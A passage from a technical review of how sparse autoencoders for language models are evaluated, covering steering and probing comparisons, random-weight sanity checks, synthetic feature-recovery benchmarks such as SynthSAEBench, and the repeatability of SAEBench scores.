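On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues got average scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 after filtering for latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs. Only part of the improvement came from the filter, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without it. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement came from rerunning the test. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun's higher scores could be due to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

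The filter also removes concepts along with their latents, so it doesn't help a user who needs one of the removed concepts. The 0.546 score is an average over the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA (0.602 at that layer) and prompting (1.075) cover all 500.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with labelled data. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics, and looked for latents whose firing predicted a tag. They kept up to 50 latent–tag pairs per forum and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the scores came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but were still below prompting.

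This shows that some latents steer well and that they can be found by their labels. It is weaker evidence that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random. Prompting also did better on the forum tags, which are simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Adding Arad's output score helped only modestly once latents had been selected by label.

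Choosing a single latent may also be a mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions were close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, as one would expect if feature splitting had divided the concept among them.

### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

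Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs should help. A probe that uses a few meaningful latents is less likely to overfit than one that uses thousands of raw numbers, so it might work better when training examples are few or mislabeled. They tested this on their 113 yes-or-no tasks, using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope.

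The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

The group chose whichever method did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have favoured SAEs by luck.

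With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The group then cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting, even where the practitioner chose them for dozens of tasks.

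Wrong labels also make the validation data unreliable, so to test the effect of label noise, the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe showed no meaningful advantage with up to half the labels flipped.

A similar direct comparison used eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Logistic regression generalised better overall. When the task was to spot the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this limit.

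The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. A team at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes when it used each latent's highest value in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes learn how to combine tokens.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

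Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released Gemma Scope, reported disappointing results in 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Another 3,850 prompts, from different datasets, included jailbreaks absent from the training set and harmless requests that looked harmful.

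An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on around 20 latents fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with fewer inputs should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

They considered whether the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation. Fine-tuning them on chat data helped but closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the reconstruction discarded information that mattered little on familiar prompts but more on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the full output of a Gemma Scope SAE, with no limit on the number of latents, lost 0.048 of AUC on the unfamiliar prompts, compared with 0.002 on familiar ones.

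The ordinary probe scored near 1, so an SAE could do worse on this task but could hardly do better. The team gave the result limited weight by itself, but together with other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, it led them to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability, though they did not call SAEs useless.

### Locating causal variables

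A method can detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular step in a computation.

Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Researchers run it on 17 + 25 and on 30 + 47, which has no carry. They then copy the components thought to hold the carry from the second run into the first. If those components hold the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

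The benchmark's main supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions specifically for the variable. The other methods learn only which fixed components to swap. These components are SAE latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, principal components, or the raw dimensions of the activation. The crudest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives averages over layers for three of the variables.

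| Method | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | A city's continent, Gemma-2 | Carrying a one, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Raw dimensions | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 48 | 35 |

DAS should perform best, since it is the only method that can build its own directions for the variable. The comparison with raw dimensions is stronger evidence against SAEs, because both rows use the same selection procedure and labels. Translating the activation into latents made the variables slightly or considerably harder to isolate. The paper calls raw dimensions "neurons", but here they are mostly residual stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons.

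The carry results are weak for every method, and on Gemma-2 they are no better than chance. The models may not use a carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition built on MIB, reports substantial improvements from entries that used non-linear functions to find the variables. An SAE's decoder is linear, so these entries search for structure that an SAE latent can't express.

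### Detection and discovery

Some researchers think these studies tested SAEs on the wrong task. In an exchange about the DeepMind report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE had found the right concepts.

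Marks preferred uses such as SHIFT, the method behind the SCR score, in which a person chooses which latents to switch off. SHIFT can stop a profession classifier from relying on gender without data that separates gender from profession, which an ordinary probe would need. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

A contributor to the DeepMind work replied that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so a large gap still counts against SAEs, whether the fault lies in the SAE or in the concept. But the contributor thought that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovering things nobody had thought to look for. A probe can't do this alone, because someone has to name the concept before training the probe.

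The best examples of discovery with SAEs so far concern datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before training any probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score comes from data that an SAE helped correct.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, the majority answer differed from the label in 25% of cases. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression had also flagged many of the same errors, and in another dataset an ordinary probe revealed the same accidental clue as an SAE. So SAEs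 have been useful for discovery, but there is little evidence that they find things other methods would miss. The practical advantage of SAEs is that many latents already have descriptions and examples online.

The results might also depend on which SAEs were used. All four studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, whose JumpReLU design came out in 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by running their probes on eight versions of the SAE, including Matryoshka, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A better design might still help with steering or causal variables, which they did not test.

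### Applications in Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents SAEs as tools for building models. Its applications fall into four groups.

- For steering, the team found a latent for Chinese that was highly active when a model answering in English slipped into Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. Activating another latent turned a modern Chinese story into classical style.
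- For evaluation, they treat the set of latents that a benchmark activates as a fingerprint. If a small part of the benchmark already activates most of that set, the rest may be redundant, and two benchmarks with similar sets may test the same abilities.
- For data, they use latents to classify toxic text in several languages and to decide what new safety training examples to write.
- For training, they add a penalty on language-specific latents to discourage unwanted switching between languages. They also amplify latents linked to repetition, which makes the model produce bad examples that reinforcement learning can then discourage.

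The last use suits SAEs, because endless repetition is rare in normal output and a developer needs examples of it. But the steering evidence is two chosen cases, with no comparison to prompting or difference-in-means. One of the team's two methods for finding a latent compares its average activation on texts with and without a property. The same texts are enough to compute a difference-in-means direction, a method that beat SAEs in AxBench.

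### Are a model's own neurons readable?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons, the units in an MLP's hidden layer, seemed impossible to interpret. Neurons need no extra training and are part of the model's own computation, so an SAE or transcoder is worth training only if its features are clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped propose the superposition hypothesis but now rejects superposition as the main reason that neurons respond to several things. Cammarata argues that a neuron usually starts with one pattern and branches into related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

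In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay contrasts this with two findings from 2023. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

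Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP units for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output, and grouped its firings by these roles. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role.

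AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Its predictions of a neuron's strong activations could also repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. New text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

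These methods differ from the 2023 ones in ways that raise the scores. The Goodfire work treats positive and negative activity separately, so a neuron with one meaning at each end no longer counts as a mixture. It concentrates on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where most of a neuron's influence lies. It also groups texts by the neuron's role in processing them, so texts about different topics can belong to the same group. These choices are reasonable, but the neurons from 2023 might also have looked better under them. The 95% figure has the usual weakness of tests against random text, which contains few near misses. None of these figures compares a neuron with an SAE latent, so they can't show which is easier to interpret.

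Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected them, quotes two OpenAI employees who thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Another commenter said the excitement came mostly from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, called it fine. Mowshowitz considers the work solid but overstated in places, and points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata also warns against reading much into a single number, because the share depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

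### Neurons inside transcoders

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons directly with the latents of transcoders trained on MLPs. To make the MLP similarly sparse, they split each neuron by sign and kept only the most active ones for each token, typically about 50.

Many transcoder latents were near copies of neurons. A latent counted as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such latents made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest. Because they fire often, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

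Neither side won every test:

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the MLP's output | Transcoders |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Neurons, after a trained correction |
| Sparse probing on Kantamneni's 113 tasks | Neurons equal or better on all eight transcoders tested |
| Readability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Readability over the full range of activations | Transcoders |
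| Finding specific two-word phrases | Transcoders |

The second result needs qualification because the researchers trained the correction, a linear map, partly to preserve the model's predictions. This gives neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to rebuild the MLP's output.

The readability results support Goodfire's view of strong activations, but that view leaves out the weaker ones. A neuron's weaker activations are more mixed than a transcoder latent's, so the transcoder still helps someone who needs to understand the whole range.

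The phrase test shows that sparse probing can mislead, because a neuron can separate the examples in a small test set without being a detector for the phrase. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, but the text on which each neuron fired most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder latents, it did in 75.6% of cases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that copies of neurons are the only latents that reliably reappear across training runs of the transcoder. Their figures support this better for narrow dictionaries than for wide ones. With about 65,000 latents, 13,000 had a close match in a second training run, and 9,600 of those were copies. With a million latents, 22,000 had a match, but only 10,500 of those were copies.

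These findings apply to dictionaries that describe an MLP. Most of the SAEs in SAEBench and AxBench read the residual stream, which has no neurons for a latent to copy.

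## Controls with random weights and with known features

Comparing an SAE with a probe or with prompting shows whether it is useful, but not how much of its score comes from what it learned. Researchers use two kinds of control to measure that. In a null test, they replace the weights in part of the SAE, or in the whole language model, with random numbers and repeat the evaluation. If the score barely changes, it is poor evidence of anything learned in training. In the second kind, they train SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and count how many of those features each SAE recovers.

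### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. They made three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction stays random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. After every training step, the researchers pull back any direction that has moved too far.
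- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's directions stay random, and only the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. All the SAEs had 32 latents per activation dimension, or about 74,000 for Gemma.

The headline results are close. The best baseline explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL disentanglement score). But "the best baseline" is a different SAE for different tests, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 show:

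| SAE (L0 of 160) | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen version does well on reconstruction and editing, but its one-latent probing score is about the same as the 0.65 SAEBench found for a single coordinate of the raw activation. The frozen decoder has the best probing score of the three but explains a third less variance than the trained SAE.

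The causal editing result depends on layer 12. At the other two sites, the trained BatchTopK SAEs scored only 0.512 and 0.533. A mask that copies nothing scores 0.5, so the baselines had almost no room to score lower than the trained SAEs.

Across all three sites, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't establish a tie, because three random seeds per SAE are too few to detect a small difference.

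### How much the soft-frozen decoder learns

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, it explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. They suspect that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. They also calculate that the probability of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 74,000 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly can't match it.

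This calculation rules out a close match but not a partial one. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Every latent in a soft-frozen SAE can therefore align with a real feature much more closely than a random direction typically would.

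The soft-frozen SAE is better described as an SAE with restricted training than as a random one, because even small movements of its directions improve its scores. Under a tighter limit of 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with any direction orthogonal to its starting one, yet the SAE explained 0.691 of the variance. With directions initialized the same way but held fixed, it explained 0.430, so the small movement closed about 60% of the gap to the fully trained SAE. The editing score was 0.681 with the 0.95 limit and 0.562 with fixed directions.

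An SAE with a frozen decoder can still train its encoder, which alone determines when a latent fires. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, which is why Chanin could shuffle an SAE's decoder without changing its probing score. For these two tests, only the SAE with a frozen encoder is a real random control, and it does clearly worse. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, in a test where guessing gives 0.5 and the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

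The study shows that an SAE can get respectable scores with decoder directions that don't closely match any feature. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that a good score is not enough to validate a dictionary. This doesn't mean that ordinary training adds nothing. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric separately. In their setup, each extra SAE took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card.

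### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained their SAEs normally and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they trained TopK SAEs on several variants:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
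- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either with or without its original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word looks different every time it appears

They then had a Llama model describe 100 latents per SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise variant scored near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits the 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

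A likely reason is that random weights change a word's vector but preserve the information about which word it is. If an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions, then x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of equally few new directions with the same coefficients z. An SAE can recover some of these directions. Many latents from the randomised models fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe correctly.

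Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, but in the randomised models it stayed low. Some latents in the trained models fired on many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which hardly ever happened in the randomised ones. An average interpretability score doesn't show this difference, because a latent for one word can score as high as a latent for an idea.

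Karvonen and colleagues responded by comparing SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. SAEs on the trained model scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly higher on automated interpretability, and lower on TPP. Labelled tests can therefore show a difference that barely appears in interpretability scores.

Some of that difference comes from the model, however. Ordinary probes on the whole residual stream were 94% accurate in the trained model and 84% in the random one, so the random model's SAEs had less information to find. Those SAEs also did about as badly as raw activation values, or worse, which suggests that they added nothing useful.

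### Image labels and edited images

A null test can also show which metrics detect that an SAE is useless. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on image models, for which people have already labelled thousands of pictures in detail. Its two datasets are CUB, which lists attributes of birds such as belly pattern, and COCO, which lists the objects in everyday photographs.

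They propose two scores. The matching score finds up to three latents for each label and measures, with F1, how well the label agrees with "at least one of these latents fires". The second, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image-editing model might turn a bird's solid belly into a striped one and leave everything else alone. The latents for "striped" should then switch on and those for "solid" should switch off:

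```
TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute
            − average change for the removed attribute
```

The change for one pair is 1 if the matched latents switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. With average changes of 0.6 for added attributes and −0.5 for removed ones, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

Klotz and colleagues calculated these scores and three older ones for trained SAEs, for an untrained TopK SAE and for random activations.

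| Metric | What it measures | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement between latents and labels | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Response to a single edited attribute | Near zero |
| MonoSemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well latents predict attributes | Little change on birds, lower on photographs |
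| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar after encoding | Lower for random activations, higher for the untrained SAE |

The CKNNA result makes sense because a random projection tends to keep neighbouring points close together without separating any concepts. The MonoSemanticity score was designed for single latents, so its failure as an average over a whole SAE is weaker evidence against it.

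The matching score rises with width even in untrained SAEs, because more latents give more chances of a lucky match. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. One-latent sparse probing also picks the best of thousands of latents, so it would benefit from the same correction.

Matching scores can mislead even after the correction. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the matching score improved as the SAEs grew to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs had latents that coincided with the labels but did not respond when only the labelled attribute changed. This makes TAPAScore more convincing than matching. However, the study compared against an untrained SAE, which is a much easier baseline to beat than a soft-frozen one, and did not try the latter.

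### Recovering 3,200 known features

None of these controls can say how many of a model's features an SAE has found. For that, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of a random handful of them:

```
x = sum over i of (bᵢ × cᵢ × fᵢ)
```

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. Features were active independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had the right size and sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

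When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The features they recovered were almost entirely the most common ones.

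Rare features contribute little to the total error, so SAEs' neglect of them is unsurprising. Their failure with equally common features is more surprising. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK has fewer other ways to reconstruct the data because it uses a fixed number of latents per activation.

This space is very crowded, as a rough calculation shows. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their combined overlap with an absent feature's direction is typically √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. Among roughly 3,180 absent features, dozens will by chance look as strong as one that is present. An encoder that reads each direction separately would therefore make many mistakes even with the correct dictionary. TopK's success shows that the directions can still be learned, but the test is hard for reasons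 that may not apply to a language model.

### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a larger attempt at the same idea, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Its features also depend on one another, as concepts in language do. For each activation, the program works as follows:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from a bell curve. The draws are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
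2. It switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few features very common (up to 40% of activations) and most of them rare (down to 0.05%).
3. It gives each active feature a random strength, averaging between 4 and 5.
4. It applies a hierarchy. A feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active, and it can't occur together with a sibling such as "bird". A stronger parent also makes the child stronger.
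5. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds the results and adds a constant vector.

The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root, and each parent feature has four children. It covers 10,880 of the features. On average, 34 features are active at once.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has true features. An SAE of this size can't recover every feature, and the scores measure how clean its latents are.

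### MCC and F1

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the directions of latents with those of the known features. It pairs them one to one so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages that similarity over the pairs.

Suppose there are two features at right angles and two latents:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Latent B | 0.96 | 0.28 |

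Both latents are closest to feature 1, and averaging those best matches would give 0.88. The one-to-one rule pairs B with feature 1 and A with feature 2, so MCC is (0.96 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.78. MCC is lower because no latent represents feature 2 well.

F1 instead measures how closely a latent's firing matches a feature's activity. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its direction. If the feature is active 100 times and the latent fires 110 times, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 90/110, its recall is 90/100 and its F1 is 0.86. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents. Duplicate latents can each get full credit on F1, so MCC is useful as well.

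### Matryoshka leads and Matching Pursuit overfits

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with L0 from 15 to 45, using five random seeds for each setting. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 overall despite explaining relatively little variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU ranked in the middle, with similar results.

Even Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The probes should score higher because they had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature, but their score shows that the activations contained the information. Every feature in this benchmark is a direction by construction, so the SAEs' errors can't come from features that aren't directions.

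L0 shifted the kind of error. A higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but raised more false alarms.

Matching Pursuit, a design absent from SAEBench's main comparison, chooses latents one at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. This gave it the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1, the opposite of Matryoshka's results.

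To find out why, the researchers kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, as expected. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps. When features overlap heavily, some feature's direction usually lies close to the remaining error, and subtracting it improves the reconstruction whether or not that feature is present. A better encoder can therefore make an SAE worse at identifying features.

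Matryoshka kept its lead in most variations of the data, including stronger correlations and a deeper hierarchy. But when the strength of each feature varied greatly, the plain L1 design had the best MCC, a result the researchers could not explain.

### Why the two studies rank designs differently

Matryoshka comes first in SynthSAEBench, but in the test with 3,200 features it was no better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU, and all three were far behind TopK. TopK's lead does not itself contradict SynthSAEBench's results, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK in their comparison.

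The obvious explanation for Matryoshka's different results is hierarchy. The 3,200 features have none, so its nested prefixes only add a constraint. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench's data, with its hierarchy, and Matryoshka still came last. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between features and their nearest latents:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
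|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They present this as confirmation that reconstruction is a poor guide. Yet the designs that explained more variance here also recovered features better, apart from a near tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. High explained variance did not guarantee good recovery, but the design that explained the most variance also recovered features best.

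The two groups used the same data, so their disagreement about Matryoshka must come from how they trained or scored their SAEs. Several differences could explain it.

Sparsity is one. The data have 34 active features on average, and Korznikov and colleagues tested L0 values of 20 and 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka has a problem with dead latents when L0 is low. At an L0 of 100, an SAE uses about three times as many latents as there are active features, well outside the range where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka ahead.

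Training may also affect the results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Matryoshka with a modified loss that revives dead latents separately in each prefix, and it did noticeably better than with the standard loss. Their prefixes contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the top three levels of the benchmark's trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. This match could have helped Matryoshka, although it also led with the deeper trees, where the match is less close.

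Width and scoring probably differed as well. With only 4,096 latents, an average recovery of 0.825 over all 16,384 features would be impossible, because one direction can't lie close to four features that are nearly at right angles to each other. Korznikov and colleagues must therefore have used wider SAEs or averaged over latents instead of features. A narrow SAE can represent only some features separately and must merge others, whereas an SAE with a latent for every feature doesn't have to merge any, so a different design may be best for each task.

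Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so the cause is still unknown. Training TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders at several widths and L0 values, with the same revival loss, and measuring both scores would help a lot to identify it.

### What synthetic tests assume

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. If an SAE fails on data that fit the theory behind SAEs exactly, it is very unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the artificial data are no harder than real data in other respects, and the test with 3,200 features may well be harder.

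Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 features in 100 dimensions to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in real SAEs. But crowding depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. For N random features in D dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour grows roughly in proportion to:

```
√(ln N / D)
```

Increasing the number of features 100-fold therefore increases overlap only modestly, while cutting the dimensions 100-fold makes it ten times larger. By the same reasoning, a typical feature among the 3,200 has a neighbour with a cosine of about 0.36. In SynthSAEBench the cosine is about 0.15, which the researchers estimate is similar to the figure for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If a billion is a sensible guess, which nobody knows, SynthSAEBench is the better stand-in for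 a language model.

The same uncertainty applies to every other setting, including how strongly features are correlated, how deep their hierarchies are and how much their strengths vary. Both tests also assume that each feature is a single direction. Some concepts in language models, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, seem to need several dimensions, and neither test includes such features.

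We can partly check a synthetic result by seeing whether it carries over to real activations. Matryoshka's lead in SynthSAEBench matches its lead on most labelled tests for Gemma-2-2B, but TopK's lead in the test with 3,200 synthetic features does not seem to carry over. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK's frozen versions competed with the trained SAE about as well as the other designs' frozen versions did, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's synthetic success to the simplified data.

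## How repeatable the scores are

For SAEBench's main comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of design, width, sparsity target and model. Repeating the training or the evaluation might have given a different score, and a gap between two designs means little if it is smaller than that variation.

Chanin audited six of the suite's evaluations in 2026: automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and both versions of sparse probing. The audit measured how much the scores vary for a fixed SAE, how they change during training, and whether they match the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data.

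### Scoring one SAE five times

A seed fixes the random choices in an evaluation, such as which 1,000 latents the interpretability test samples. Chanin scored a 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE five times, each time with a different seed. The SAE stayed the same, so all the spread in its scores is reseed noise.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
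| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
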